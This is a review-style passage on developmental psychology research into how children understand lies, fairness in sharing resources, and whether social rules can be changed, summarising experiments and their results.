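Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013), in *Right and righteous*, studied 128 children aged 3 to 5. The children associated "lie", "mistake" and "wrong" with false statements, and "truth" and "right" with true ones. But they showed little awareness that someone who lies knows the facts and someone who makes a mistake doesn't. They did worse than chance when they had to keep track of what the speaker knew.

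The bread may explain the difference. Giving someone mouldy bread on purpose is nasty, and a child can see this without a definition of lying. If she thinks "lie" is a worse word than "mistake", she can simply apply it to the nasty character. If so, Siegal and Peterson's result would support the claim that evaluation comes first, because children would use the word correctly only when they had a moral judgment to guide them. Nobody has shown that the children reasoned this way. A fair test would use the same pair of characters in a story where the false statement does no harm.

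*Unintentional and intentional falsehoods* (D'Esterre, Rizzo and Killen, 2019) describes a 1995 study by Peterson which suggests that some errors come from misreading the speaker's intention. Children aged 5 to 7 heard about a character who said something untrue because of a memory lapse. Those who thought he was trying to tell the truth said it wasn't a lie, and those who thought he wasn't trying said it was. Both groups seem to have had an idea of lying close to the adult one, but they disagreed about what he intended.

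Better questions reduce the difference between how children use the word "lie" and how they judge the act morally, but they don't eliminate it. Children of 5 or 6 can sometimes use a speaker's intention to decide whether he lied. At other times they rely on whether the statement was true, even when they have heard what he intended.

### When "lie" becomes a bad word

Lyon and colleagues also studied how children come to both identify lies and condemn them. In their first study, with 104 children aged 2 to 5, characters named an object correctly or incorrectly. Even the youngest children reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. The ability to call these statements "truth" and "lie" came later, together with a good opinion of true statements and the word "truth", and a bad opinion of false statements and the word "lie".

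A 2-year-old already objects when someone calls a cup a shoe, but she doesn't seem to be condemning anyone. By about 4, she has a word for such statements and thinks they are bad. Lyon and colleagues see this as a preference for accuracy that grows into a moral idea. But the characters the children judged had no stated motive, so the children may have disapproved of the statements just for being wrong. That would fit the second study, in which children had difficulty with mistakes.

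Young children also call some things lies that are bad but not false, as Piaget noticed with swearing. In *Does valence matter?* by Wandrey, Quas and Lyon (2012), 51 children aged 4 to 6 saw characters who admitted or denied doing something good or bad. The children were better at telling truth-tellers from liars when the act was good. If a boy truthfully admits that he broke a toy, for example, a young child may call this a lie because breaking the toy was bad. Wandrey and colleagues conclude that children first apply "lie" to bad acts and "truth" to good ones, and only gradually separate honesty from good behaviour. They warn that researchers who use stories about misdeeds will underestimate what children know about truth and lies.

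Children's experience may also affect whether they first learn that lies are false or that lies are wrong. In *Young children's competency to take the oath*, Lyon, Carrick and Quas (2010) tested children aged 4 to 6, some of whom had been maltreated. The maltreated children's answers suggested that they were more sensitive than the others to the wrongness of lying. Some of them seemed to know that lies are bad before they knew that lies are false, so that "lie" at first meant little more to them than something bad.

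### Knowing a lie and minding it

Theory of mind might help children understand the word "lie", make moral judgments about lying, or both. Vendetti and colleagues (2019) tested this with 54 four-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds in Canadian daycare centres. Each child heard eight stories. In some, a character had done something wrong, such as not brushing her teeth, and either denied or admitted it. In others, a character disliked something, such as a book from her father, and either said she liked it or told the truth.

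After each story, the researchers asked whether the statement was a lie and, separately, whether it was the truth. A child got credit only for answering both correctly, so a child who guessed would get credit a quarter of the time. Four-year-olds were right about half the time and five-year-olds about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also asked whether it was good or bad that the character had said it. These ratings, added up over the stories, could range from −8 to 8.

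| | Lies identified (out of 4) | Truths identified (out of 4) | Rating of lies | Rating of truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 4 | 2.35 | 2.00 | −1.26 | −0.37 |
| Age 5 | 2.98 | 3.22 | −2.91 | 2.11 |

The difference between the 4-year-olds' two ratings could easily have been due to chance. The 4-year-olds also thought liars and truth-tellers should get into about the same amount of trouble. The 5-year-olds clearly preferred truths. Children overall judged lies about misdeeds more harshly than polite lies.

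The researchers measured theory of mind with two kinds of question. A first-order question is about what someone believes, for example where Jill will look for a ball that Peter moved while she was out. A second-order question is about what one person believes about another person's belief. In the second-order story, Sarah moves John's book from under his blanket to his toy box. John sees her, but she doesn't notice him. The child is then asked where Sarah thinks John will look. To answer correctly, the child has to ignore that John knows where the book is.

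Children who did better on first-order questions were better at identifying lies and truths. Those who passed the second-order question judged lies more negatively and wanted more punishment for them, but did not judge truths differently. Vendetti and colleagues suggest that a child can recognise a lie by thinking about the speaker alone, but needs to consider what the speaker and the listener think about each other to see why it is wrong.

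The second link is weaker than the first. Of the differences between children that the other measures left unexplained, first-order understanding accounted for 15% to 19% in identifying statements, and second-order understanding for about 5% in judging lies. The researchers asked only one second-order question, and about a third of the children got it right. For the first link, Vendetti and colleagues suggest that the children were thinking about the speaker's beliefs, but the results can't show this. All the speakers knew the facts, so a child who thought that "lie" just means "false" could have answered every question correctly.

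These 4-year-olds seem to contradict Wimmer's, because they could often use the word but did not mind the lie. Part of the reason may be that the honest characters in the stories had either misbehaved or said something unkind. If young children confuse bad acts with bad statements, they would rate those characters lower too. In 1992, Kay Bussey had found that 4-year-olds did judge lies about misdeeds more negatively than truths, though the difference was smaller than among older children. Wimmer's study also tested a different judgment. A child can approve of Tom's wish to help his sister find the biscuits without seeing anything wrong with a girl who falsely says she brushed her teeth. Approving of Tom draws on a concern about helping and hurting that shows up early. To see that the girl did something wrong, the child has to understand that leaving her father with a false belief wrongs him,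 even if he never finds out.

D'Esterre and colleagues studied how theory of mind relates to children's judgments of honest mistakes, in 122 children aged 4 to 10. In their story, Sam forgets to pack drinks for a school trip, but Sam's brother puts some in the bag during the night without Sam knowing. Taylor packs drinks and knows it. When the teacher offers spare drinks to anyone without, both say they have none. Children with a better theory of mind judged Sam more favourably than Taylor. The best predictor of a child's judgments was whether she understood Sam's false belief, and this still predicted them after the researchers allowed for her age and her score on standard tests.

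The skills that help children see what is wrong with a lie also make them better at lying. Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children’s Lying Behavior*, told children aged 3 to 8 not to peek at a toy. Most peeked and later lied about it. Children with better first-order understanding were more likely to deny peeking, and those with better second-order understanding were better at keeping their story consistent afterwards.

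### Polite and modest lies

From a very early age, children encounter lies that adults approve of. According to *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers*, even 3-year-olds will tell an adult with a red mark on his face that he looks fine for a photograph. *Lying and Truth-Telling in Children* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2010) compared the judgments of 120 children aged 7, 9 and 11 with their own behaviour, and found that older children were more lenient towards polite lies and readier to tell them, though they still rated them as somewhat bad.

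Kang Lee, Catherine Ann Cameron and their colleagues (1997) asked whether this leniency depends on culture. They told Chinese and Canadian children aged 7, 9 and 11 about characters who did something good or bad and then lied or told the truth about it. In one story, a child secretly cleans up the schoolyard and denies it when the teacher asks. Children in both countries disapproved of lying to hide a misdeed and approved of owning up, but they disagreed about good deeds. Canadian children thought the character should admit to cleaning the yard. With age, Chinese children came to think less of admitting it and better of denying it, which they saw as modest.

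In a 2001 study, Genyue Fu, Lee and their colleagues found that Canadian adults called these denials lies, but Chinese adults did not. Children's labels differed less. In 2007 the same researchers reported that most children aged 7 to 11 in both countries labelled lies as lies and truths as truths, even in stories where they disagreed about which to tell. Chinese children were more willing to tell a lie that helped a group but harmed one person, and Canadian children were more willing to tell one that helped one person but harmed the group.

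Younger Chinese children's approval of a statement affects whether they see it as a lie. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, 4- and 5-year-olds were more likely to see an untrue statement as the truth when it benefited both sides than when it benefited only the speaker, and they judged it more kindly. The 5-year-olds identified untrue statements more accurately than the 4-year-olds and relied on truth more in their moral judgments. This looks like the confusion of honesty with good behaviour that Wandrey and colleagues found, except that these children seem to confuse honesty with good results. This explanation fits the Chinese adults in 2001 less well, because they presumably knew that the denials were untrue.

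In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Ma, Chen and Yik (2026) studied when Chinese children start to give weight to modesty. They told 97 children aged 5 to 11 and 49 college students about two characters who each got two of four test questions right when their classmates got none. One told the truth, and the other claimed to have got none right either. More children (69%) than adults (51%) thought the truthful character deserved more praise. When the untruthful character had boasted instead, 99% of the children preferred the truthful one.

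About 56% of the children and 90% of the adults recognised the character who played down the score as the more modest, and these participants favoured the truthful character less. Among children who did not recognise this, the preference for honesty grew stronger with age. Participants who recognised that the modest character had lied were on the whole more inclined to favour the truthful one. This suggests that those who had learned what counts as modest still valued honesty, but weighed it against modesty. Chinese schools teach modesty directly, and Ma and colleagues mention a parable about boasting in the official third-grade textbook.

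For compliments and test results, the Chinese participants may be applying the same standard as the Canadians to different facts. Where everybody expects people to play down their successes, a listener may not believe "I did badly", and a statement that deceives nobody hardly counts as a lie. This explanation doesn't fit the schoolyard story, because the teacher doesn't know who cleaned the yard and will be wrong about it if she believes the child. Chinese and Canadian children can agree that she ends up with a false belief and still disagree about whether the child should have told her the truth, because they disagree about how much modesty matters.

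## How the concept of fairness changes

Psychologists study children's ideas of fairness mostly by asking them to divide things such as sweets, stickers or school supplies. Children usually argue about what fairness requires rather than against fairness itself, because a fair share can be an equal share, a share in proportion to work, or a larger share for someone who has less. A child who changes her mind about a division may have a new idea of fairness, or she may have learned something new about the people sharing.

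Suppose Ida and Omar rake leaves for a neighbour, who gives them six sweets. Ida filled four baskets and Omar filled two. Ida already had two sweets, and Omar had none.

| Principle | Ida gets | Omar gets | What each then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: the same for everyone | 3 | 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Merit: in proportion to work | 4 | 2 | 6 and 2 |
| Need: more for the one who has less | 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 |

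Another idea of fairness is redress, which means making up for an earlier unfairness. If a teacher gave Ida both of the morning's sweets when each child should have had one, redress leads to the same division as need. If Ida's grandmother gave her the two sweets for her birthday, Omar still has less, but nobody has wronged him, so there is nothing to redress.

Two children can both say "three each" for different reasons. One thinks that everyone should always get the same. The other thinks that Ida should get more because of her work but less because her pocket is full, and settles halfway between 4 and 2. A researcher can tell them apart by changing a fact and asking again, as Wainryb did. If Ida's pocket is empty, the first child still says three each, but the second now wants Ida to have more.

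### Equal shares, merit and need

In 1977 the psychologist William Damon described children's reasoning about sharing as a series of levels. *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) summarises early research of this kind, in which children heard stories about sharing. The youngest favoured themselves or the main character, children at the next level insisted on strict equality, and those at later levels gave more to people who had worked harder or needed more. When the same researchers put children in similar real situations, the children tended to favour themselves.

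On this account, a 5-year-old would give Ida and Omar three sweets each, and would consider the raking only some years later. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* also dates children's use of need and merit to the end of primary school.

Later experiments found signs of both equality and merit much earlier. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* reports that 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet got both of two items than when each puppet got one, as if they had expected equal shares. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe 15-month-olds who watched one person repeatedly divide things equally and another divide them unequally. Most then chose the person who had divided equally. Smith and colleagues add that children in their second year expect unequal rewards after unequal effort.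 Like babies' preference for helpers, these reactions need not be moral judgments. Killen and Dahl (2021), in *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, call them precursors of morality.

By age 3, children can take merit into account when sharing, even if it means keeping less for themselves. In *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others*, Kanngiesser and Warneken (2012) had 3- and 5-year-olds collect coins with a puppet and then exchange them for stickers. The children kept fewer stickers when they had collected less than the puppet than when they had collected more. But few gave away more than half, even when the puppet had done more of the work.

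Children seem to start considering need later, at least in some tasks. Killen and Dahl describe a 2016 study by Rizzo and colleagues in which children divided luxuries, which are nice to have, and necessities, which keep people from getting sick. Children aged 3 to 5 treated the two alike. Those aged 6 to 8 gave more of the luxuries to people who had worked hard, but shared the necessities equally so that everyone would be all right. Both age groups shared the necessities equally, but the older children had a reason that the younger ones did not seem to have, so a study that recorded only those shares would miss the change.

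Some of the change may have little to do with ideas of fairness. *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children’s developing preferences for equitable distributions* reports that only preschoolers who understood how a number word stands for an exact quantity could remember how they had divided things. A 4-year-old who hands out sweets one each until they are gone may not know another way to divide them. Understanding other people matters too. Glidden, Yee and Killen (2025), in *Social and Moral Development in Childhood and Adolescence*, report that 3- and 4-year-olds who could tell whether someone had knocked over a tower of blocks on purpose were more likely to give things to those who needed them or had less. So the order in which children come to use merit and need may depend on the child and the task.

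### Knowing the rule and keeping the stickers

Smith and colleagues tested whether children share equally when they say they should. At the Museum of Science in Boston, they gave children aged 3 to 8 four stickers each. Some could put any number in an envelope for a child who would come later. Others said how many they *should* give. In a second study, a third group predicted how many they *would* give.

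| Age | Should give | Would give | Did give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of all ages said that they should give about half, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds came close to doing so. The results did not support any of the three explanations the researchers tested for this gap. Young children believed that the rule applied to themselves as well as to other people. They also did not seem to expect other children to be selfish, since the youngest guessed that another child had left them an average of 2.82 stickers out of four. Nor did they seem to intend to share and then give in to temptation, since the younger children predicted quite accurately that they would keep most of the stickers. Children who were better at holding back an automatic response, such as saying "day" when they saw a picture of a sun, were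 no more generous than others of the same age.

Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the rule at 3, and that it comes to matter more to them when sharing means giving something up. In the toy model, the strength of the concern increases while the child's beliefs stay the same. This would be a change in what children value. It is one of the few findings in this literature that can't easily be explained by children learning a new fact about the world, since 3-year-olds already understand that a child who gets no stickers has none.

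The youngest children may not have held the value at all, though, and may have just learned that adults like the answer "half". When Smith and colleagues asked for reasons, 90% of the 3- and 4-year-olds who had said what they should give, and whose answers the researchers could classify, mentioned fairness or kindness. Only 20% of those who had actually shared did so, compared with 81% of the 7- and 8-year-olds who had shared. The researchers think that children share more as they increasingly consider how fairness applies to their own behaviour. But a child who has just kept all four stickers can hardly say that she did it to be fair, so her reason may only describe her choice, not explain it. The youngest group that shared also had only 11 children.

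### Throwing the fifth eraser away

In 2012, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson reported that children aged 6 to 8 would rather throw something away than create an inequality. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, repeated one of Shaw and Olson's experiments with 120 Finnish children, 24 at each age from 4 to 8. An assistant gave two erasers to the child and two to an absent child called Emil or Emilia, and had one left. She asked whether she should give it to the child who was present or throw it away.

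In the experiment, 58% of the 4-year-olds took the eraser, but only 4% of the 8-year-olds did. Children usually dislike waste, and when an assistant had two erasers left over for two other children, 79% of participants told her to hand them out.

Children may also throw the eraser away to look fair. In a 2014 essay for ProSocial World, a researcher who ran such experiments reports that children were much more likely to take the extra item when they thought the experimenter wouldn't know. Some of the Finnish children said this was true of them. The wish to look fair still needs explaining, because it makes sense only if other people value fairness. The researcher also questions whether the purpose of fairness is to avoid inequality.

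An alternative is that fairness requires impartiality, which means not favouring anyone without a good reason. Antfolk and colleagues describe an experiment with lottery wheels in which 4- and 6-year-olds preferred the wheel that gave them the better chance of winning, while 8-year-olds preferred a fair one. A fair wheel gives unequal results, since one person wins and the other loses, but it favours nobody. Antfolk and colleagues also asked the Finnish children to divide five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. Of the 63 children aged 6 to 8, 52 gave everyone one eraser and threw the fifth away, compared with 22 of the 43 younger children. The children gave siblings and friends hardly more than strangers. This looks impartial, but children also dislike getting less than others, as a child would have if she had given the fifth eraser to her sister.

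Two other findings fit impartiality less well. Drell's dissertation on inequality that people choose, *I only want one!*, found that 6- and 8-year-olds objected to it mainly because everyone was supposed to end up with the same. Suppose Omar wants only one sweet and Ida takes the other five. Nobody has favoured Ida, so someone who cares only about impartiality would have no complaint, but many 6-year-olds apparently would. *Factors of children's allocation behavior* found that children threw tokens away to make shares equal in only 20.7% of cases. They did so most readily when sharing with a child they disliked, and 70% did so when there were also few tokens. A child who cared only about equal shares would be just as ready to throw tokens away when sharing with a friend.

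### Getting less and getting more

*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) summarises research in which children begin to object to having less than others at about age 4, but to having more only at about age 8. Psychologists call the first objection disadvantageous inequity aversion and the second advantageous inequity aversion.

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested whether children would reject food to avoid getting less than another child, or to avoid getting more. They studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat facing each other, and an experimenter set out treats for both. One child could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither got anything. Some of these children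 decided about divisions that gave them one treat and the other child four, and others about the reverse. All of them also decided about equal divisions of one treat each, so that the researchers could see how often they rejected food for other reasons.

In all seven societies, children came to reject getting one treat when the other child got four. They did so by age 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States, but not until about age 10 at the Mexican site, a small Maya community where most of the children knew each other. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to reject getting four treats when the other child got one, and they did so several years later.

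In all seven societies, some children gave up their one treat so that another child wouldn't get four. They may have been defending fairness, or they may not have wanted a rival to get ahead. Blake and colleagues think either is possible. Turning down four treats when the other child would get only one is better evidence of a concern for fairness, because a child who does this isn't trying to stay ahead of a rival. The researchers found this second kind of refusal in only three of the societies.

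The children who accepted four treats may still have cared about fairness. Rejecting the division would also have taken away the other child's only treat, and a girl in Peru might reasonably think that wasting all five treats is worse than dividing them unequally. Blake and colleagues also warn that advantageous inequity aversion may appear in adolescence or adulthood in places where they didn't see it in childhood.

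They also suggest that Uganda joined the two rich Western countries because the Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own norms of equality. But *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition* reports that Ugandan children, unlike American ones, tended to share things out unequally rather than throw any away. The results may differ because the children came from different communities, or because refusing a tray of food and putting an item in the bin are different acts.

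### Work and reward in three societies

The weight children give to merit may vary between societies even more than the weight they give to equality. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared how German, Samburu and Hai||om children aged 4 to 11 divided what they had earned by working together. The Samburu children came from a remote part of Kenya, and their families live mainly from livestock, with elders holding authority. The Hai||om children came from rural Namibia, and their families gather wild food, sometimes work for wages and treat one another as equals.

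The German children divided the rewards precisely in proportion to what each had produced. The Samburu children ignored merit, and BOLD's *Some basic notions of fairness are culturally constructed* notes that they shared the most unequally of the three groups when both children had contributed the same. The Hai||om children shared more equally than the others and gave merit only a small role. In the sweets example, a German child would give Ida four and Omar two, while a Hai||om child would come closer to three each.

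Schäfer and colleagues conclude that some basic notions of fairness are norms that cultures construct. But the idea of merit also exists outside the West. *Preschoolers’ Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies* reports that 81 Chinese and Japanese children, aged 5 on average, could use merit to divide the benefits of joint work.

Children who share differently may still have the same idea of what is right. The 3-year-olds in Boston, for example, kept stickers that they thought they should share. Jacobs Foundation researchers who studied sharing in Kenya and Germany also asked children to judge how others shared. The children watched one pair take turns at a game and another pair in which one child kept the rewards for himself. Most of the Kenyan children said the child who kept the rewards had played the right way, while all the German children said taking turns was right. At least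 in this game, the two groups seem to have learned different standards, not just different habits.

Wainryb's question still applies to these standards, because the children may have believed different things about the game. A Kenyan child who thought it was a contest could consider it fair to keep the rewards and still share food with a hungry friend. A Hai||om child might divide rewards equally because families who gather food know that whoever finds little today may find a lot tomorrow. The Hai||om and German children might then both want everyone to get what they are due, but live in circumstances where different rules achieve it. To test this, researchers would have to ask German children about a group that lives by gathering, and Hai||om children about people on fixed wages.

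### Inequalities that are hard to see

Children sometimes don't know that one person already has more than another. A teacher who gives Ida and Omar three sweets each may not know about the two in Ida's pocket. Rizzo, Li and colleagues (2018) call this a hidden inequality in *Lying, Negligence, or Lack of Knowledge*. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group told children about someone who divided two things between two recipients without knowing that one of them already had more. Children who didn't yet understand false beliefs thought the person had better intentions if the recipient who had less happened to get more. Children who did understand them judged the person's intentions the same either way, since the person couldn't have known.

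In the 2018 study, 121 children aged 3 to 13 heard about someone who asks for supplies without realising that she already has them, which may leave another child without any. Younger children who disapproved tended to accuse her of lying, while older ones said that she should have checked. Older children judged her more accurately, largely because they better understood what she intended. The study gives no reason to think that they cared more or less about fairness than younger children did.

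Children can also see an inequality without knowing what caused it. Killen and Dahl describe a 2016 study in which Laura Elenbaas and colleagues showed children two schools, one attended by African American children and the other by European American children. One school had fewer educational supplies, and the children decided how to hand out more. Children aged 5 and 6 favoured the school whose pupils were like themselves. Those aged 10 and 11 showed no such bias, and gave more when the school with African American pupils had less.

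Both age groups had seen which school had less, so knowing about the shortage doesn't by itself explain why the older children judged differently. The children's reasons suggest what else may have mattered. Some wanted to make up for the past shortage, others wanted to "give the same to both schools", and some thought the better-off school should get more because "maybe they worked more". This last group combined the principle of merit with a guess about how the school got its supplies. If they had learned that the pupils hadn't earned the supplies, merit would have given these children no reason to favour that school.

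Mariah Kornbluh and colleagues found that adolescents who explained poverty by obstacles in society, and not only by lack of effort, were more likely to divide things by need than by merit. Learning about those obstacles may have changed what they consider fair. But as with beliefs about harm, the moral judgment may also shape the belief, since people who already want to help the poor may be more willing to think that the poor aren't to blame. People's own advantages may also affect what they notice. Rizzo and colleagues cite an experiment in which children whose group had more than another did worse afterwards at working out what other people were thinking.

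### One concern, several principles or local rules?

At 5, a girl might give Ida and Omar three sweets each. At 8, she might give Ida four because Ida raked more leaves. At 11, she might give Omar four after learning that the teacher has been giving Ida's class more sweets all year.

Her three answers could all express the same concern, that nobody should get more without a good reason. At 5 she knew of no good reason, at 8 she noticed the work, and at 11 she learned about the teacher. This reading is supported by the 8-year-olds who chose the fair wheel, the children who treated siblings and strangers alike, and those who shared luxuries differently from necessities.

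However, caring about impartiality isn't enough for her to know which reasons are good. The fact that Ida raked twice as much is relevant to dividing the sweets only if the girl also thinks that work deserves reward. Two impartial people who know everything about Ida and Omar can still disagree about whether the raking matters more than the empty pocket. So if the girl always cared about impartiality, she must also have had, or acquired, views about merit and need that are values in their own right.

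On Damon's account, she moved from one principle to another, which fits only some of the evidence. Drell's 6-year-olds, who objected even when someone chose to have less, seem to hold equality as a principle. So do the younger children in a study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, which Killen and Dahl cite to show that the preference for equality weakens between 3 and 8 as children accept more reasons for giving someone extra. But 3-year-olds who reward work and 8-year-olds who still share medicine equally don't fit a sequence in which each principle replaces the last. The evidence better fits the view that children keep equality as a starting point and accept more reasons to depart from it as they get older.

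Which reasons children accept depends partly on where they grow up. The Samburu and German children provide the clearest evidence that children learn these reasons from the people around them, and the Ugandan children may be another example. Children may also learn to expect equal shares. Forbes and colleagues report that infants' sense of fairness at 9 months was related to how they shared, which suggests that experience plays a part that early. Learning from the community does not explain as well why the children in Boston could state a rule at 3 but did not follow it until they were 7 or 8. For several years they knew what their community calls fair but cared more about the stickers.

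## How children come to see rules as made and changeable

A child can follow the local rule for sharing sweets without knowing where it came from or whether she could replace it. Piaget studied children's ideas about rules by asking them about marbles, a game they played among themselves. The younger ones told him that adults or God had invented the rules and that it would be wrong to change them. By about 10 to 12, children thought the players had agreed on the rules and could change them if they all wanted to.

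Piaget concluded from the younger children's answers that they regarded every rule as sacred. Nobes and Pawson (2003), in *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, point out that he asked only about rules that came from the children's elders. He asked some children whether they could change the rules themselves and others about changes that he, an adult, proposed, but he didn't report whether their answers differed. A 6-year-old who says she can't change the rules of marbles may simply know that the older boys wouldn't let her.

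Children's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Nobes and Pawson cite a 1983 study in which Philip Davidson, Turiel and Black asked children whether it was all right to change a rule. For conventional rules, 89% said yes, but for moral rules only 18% did. When asked whether the children in the story could *get* the rule changed, just 7% said yes for either kind. The second question is about power, and the children were probably right that those in the story lacked it.

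### Whose rule is it?

Nobes and Pawson told 129 London children aged 4 to 9 stories in which either adults or children made a rule, and either an adult or a child wanted to change it. In one story, either the teachers at a school or the children in a class ban talking in a corner of the classroom. The children in the study thought adults' rules were harder to change than children's rules. They thought it almost as wrong for children to change an adult's rule as to change a moral one.

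So part of what Piaget saw as reverence for rules was a belief about who is in charge, which children can revise without changing their idea of what a rule is. But this doesn't explain why the children judged familiar customs in the stories, such as the one against men wearing nail polish, to be about as hard to change as moral rules. They may have reasoned that a single class or workplace has no right to change a custom that everybody shares.

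Children take a convention seriously even when they hear it from another child. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds chose items for a pretend tea party, then heard someone recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what people always use than when the speaker gave a personal preference. Whether the speaker was an adult or a child made no difference. But the children conformed to the convention only 28% of the time.

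In *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules* (2017), Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello studied what happens when children make the rules themselves. They gave groups of three children a box of ropes, wooden cubes and marbles, and asked them to invent a game. Most groups invented a test of skill, such as knocking down a tower with marbles. An adult then taught each game to another group as if it already existed. Later, a puppet asked each child to explain the game, broke one of its rules, and suggested changes, such as tapping an object on the floor before using it or giving the game a new aim. The puppet also asked about a player with broken arms who could only use his feet.

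The 5- and 7-year-olds corrected the puppet whether or not they had invented the rules. But the 5-year-olds were much more willing to change rules they had made than rules an adult had taught them. The 7-year-olds treated both as equally changeable, and they allowed fewer changes to their own rules than the 5-year-olds did. Hardecker and colleagues think the older children understood that any rule gets its force from agreement and commitment. A 5-year-old seems to need to see a rule made before she realises that somebody made it. She may also think she can do as she likes with her own game.

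Younger children also take agreement into account when the rules aren't theirs. In *Young children consider individual authority and collective agreement when deciding who can change rules*, Zhao and Kushnir showed children aged 4 to 7 videos of other children playing simple sorting and stacking games, alone or in groups. When judging who could change the rules, the children considered both a person's authority and whether the group agreed. Piaget had expected this ability to develop several years later in childhood.

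### Accepting and rejecting conventions

A child who knows that people can change a rule may still not know why anyone should follow it in the meantime. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), Turiel described how people answer this question between the ages of 6 and 25. He interviewed them about stories; in one, a boy whose parents taught him to use first names calls his teachers by theirs, and they object. Turiel found seven levels of thinking, which alternate between accepting and rejecting conventions. The answers in the table are invented to illustrate the levels.

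| Level and rough age | What a convention is | Should he call her Mrs Jones? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (6–7) | What people regularly do | Yes, because that's what teachers are called |
| 2 (8–9) | Only what some people do | No, because some children call their teachers by first names |
| 3 (10–11) | A rule laid down by those in charge | Yes, because this school has a rule about it |
| 4 (12–13) | An arbitrary expectation, even if there is a rule | No, because it's only a name and the rule is silly |
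| 5 (14–16) | Part of a social system with fixed roles | Yes, because a school needs to show who is the teacher |
| 6 (17–18) | A standard that survives through habit | No, because the school would run just as well without it |
| 7 (18–25) | A shared way of making dealings with others easier | Yes, because everyone knows what it means, though another sign would do |

This sequence is a better candidate for conceptual change than anything in children's basic judgments about harm, which seem to change mainly as children learn what hurts people. The 10-year-old and the 15-year-old in the table give the same verdict, but the younger child appeals to a rule and the older one to the structure of a school. In Carey's terms, the core of the concept has changed. The step from the first level to the second also looks like a differentiation, because the child stops treating "people do this" and "people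 should do this" as one idea.

Children's views of rules don't seem to change only because they learn more facts about society, since the same fact would affect them differently at each level. For example, a 6-year-old might be baffled to learn that pupils at another school call teachers by their first names. An 8-year-old would take this as proof that titles don't matter, and a 10-year-old would think it irrelevant because her own school has a rule. A 20-year-old would see it as confirming that any sign can work if people share it. If only their factual beliefs differed, telling them all the same fact should bring their answers closer together.

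One weakness of the levels as evidence is that, like Kohlberg's stages, they depend on how well people explain themselves. Another is that a 12-year-old who calls a rule silly may have come to value independence more without changing her idea of what a convention is. The lowest level, at which a child thinks of a convention as whatever people regularly do, also fits badly with the preschoolers who said that pajamas at school would be fine if the teacher allowed them. A child who thinks this way has no obvious reason to let a teacher suspend a convention. Perhaps younger children can correctly take a teacher's permission into account before they can say what the rule is for.

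### "It does not go like this!"

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether very young children distinguish how people usually do something from how one ought to do it. Children of 2 or 3 can't answer Turiel's questions about titles, so the researchers watched whether they objected when a puppet called Max played a game wrongly. In one game, "daxing", the player uses a stick to push a block across a board into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and called this a mistake. In a control version, she showed the same two actions without naming either or calling either wrong. Max then tipped the board.

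The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. The 3-year-olds corrected Max much more often when tipping was a mistake, and they appealed to a rule, saying things like "It does not go like this!" The 2-year-olds also objected more then, but mostly with orders such as "Take the stick!"

In a second experiment, all the children learned a game called daxing, played with building blocks and holes in a wall. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The 3-year-olds protested when he had said he was going to dax, but mostly let him build when he had said he would rather do that. The 2-year-olds showed a similar pattern in a simpler version.

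Rakoczy and colleagues suggest how to reconcile this with Piaget. Piaget studied whether children know that a convention could have been different, while Rakoczy's group studied whether they know that it must be followed. A child could understand that "this is how daxing goes" before realising that daxing could have been another game. The children who invented games in Hardecker's study fit this order, since they were already enforcing rules at 5 but regarded an adult's rules as less open to change than their own.

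Others doubt that a toddler's protest shows any grasp of a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that children dislike it when something familiar goes differently, and expect to miss out on the approval that usually follows. By 18 to 36 months, some have learned that saying "No!" or "must" makes other people change what they are doing. This could explain the protests in the game with the tipped board, but it doesn't easily explain why the children let Max build with the same blocks after he had said he wasn't playing. A simpler habit of protesting whenever someone says one thing and does another could explain that as well.

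Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) tested 48 three-year-olds in *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices*. Half learned a game in which players folded red paper and put it in one box, and tore up yellow paper and put it in another. The other half painted pictures with the experimenter and a puppet, Bilbo, and then helped to put the pictures away. In some trials Bilbo did what he should. In others he tore up the red paper during the game, or the experimenter's picture after the painting. Sometimes he first announced that he didn't want to take part and would rather make snippets. Each child also saw a version with clay, and so could protest in up to two trials of each kind. The table shows the average number of trials in which children protested.

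| What Bilbo says and does | Breaking a game rule | Destroying someone's work |
|---|---|---|
| Says he will take part, and does it properly | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Says he will take part, then does the wrong thing | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Says he won't take part, then does the wrong thing | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Bilbo's announcement that he was opting out reduced protest about the game. The drop for the pictures was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. However, children objected about equally often in both cases after he opted out, and Josephs and Rakoczy tested the two drops separately. The table alone is therefore modest evidence that children treat the two kinds of rule differently.

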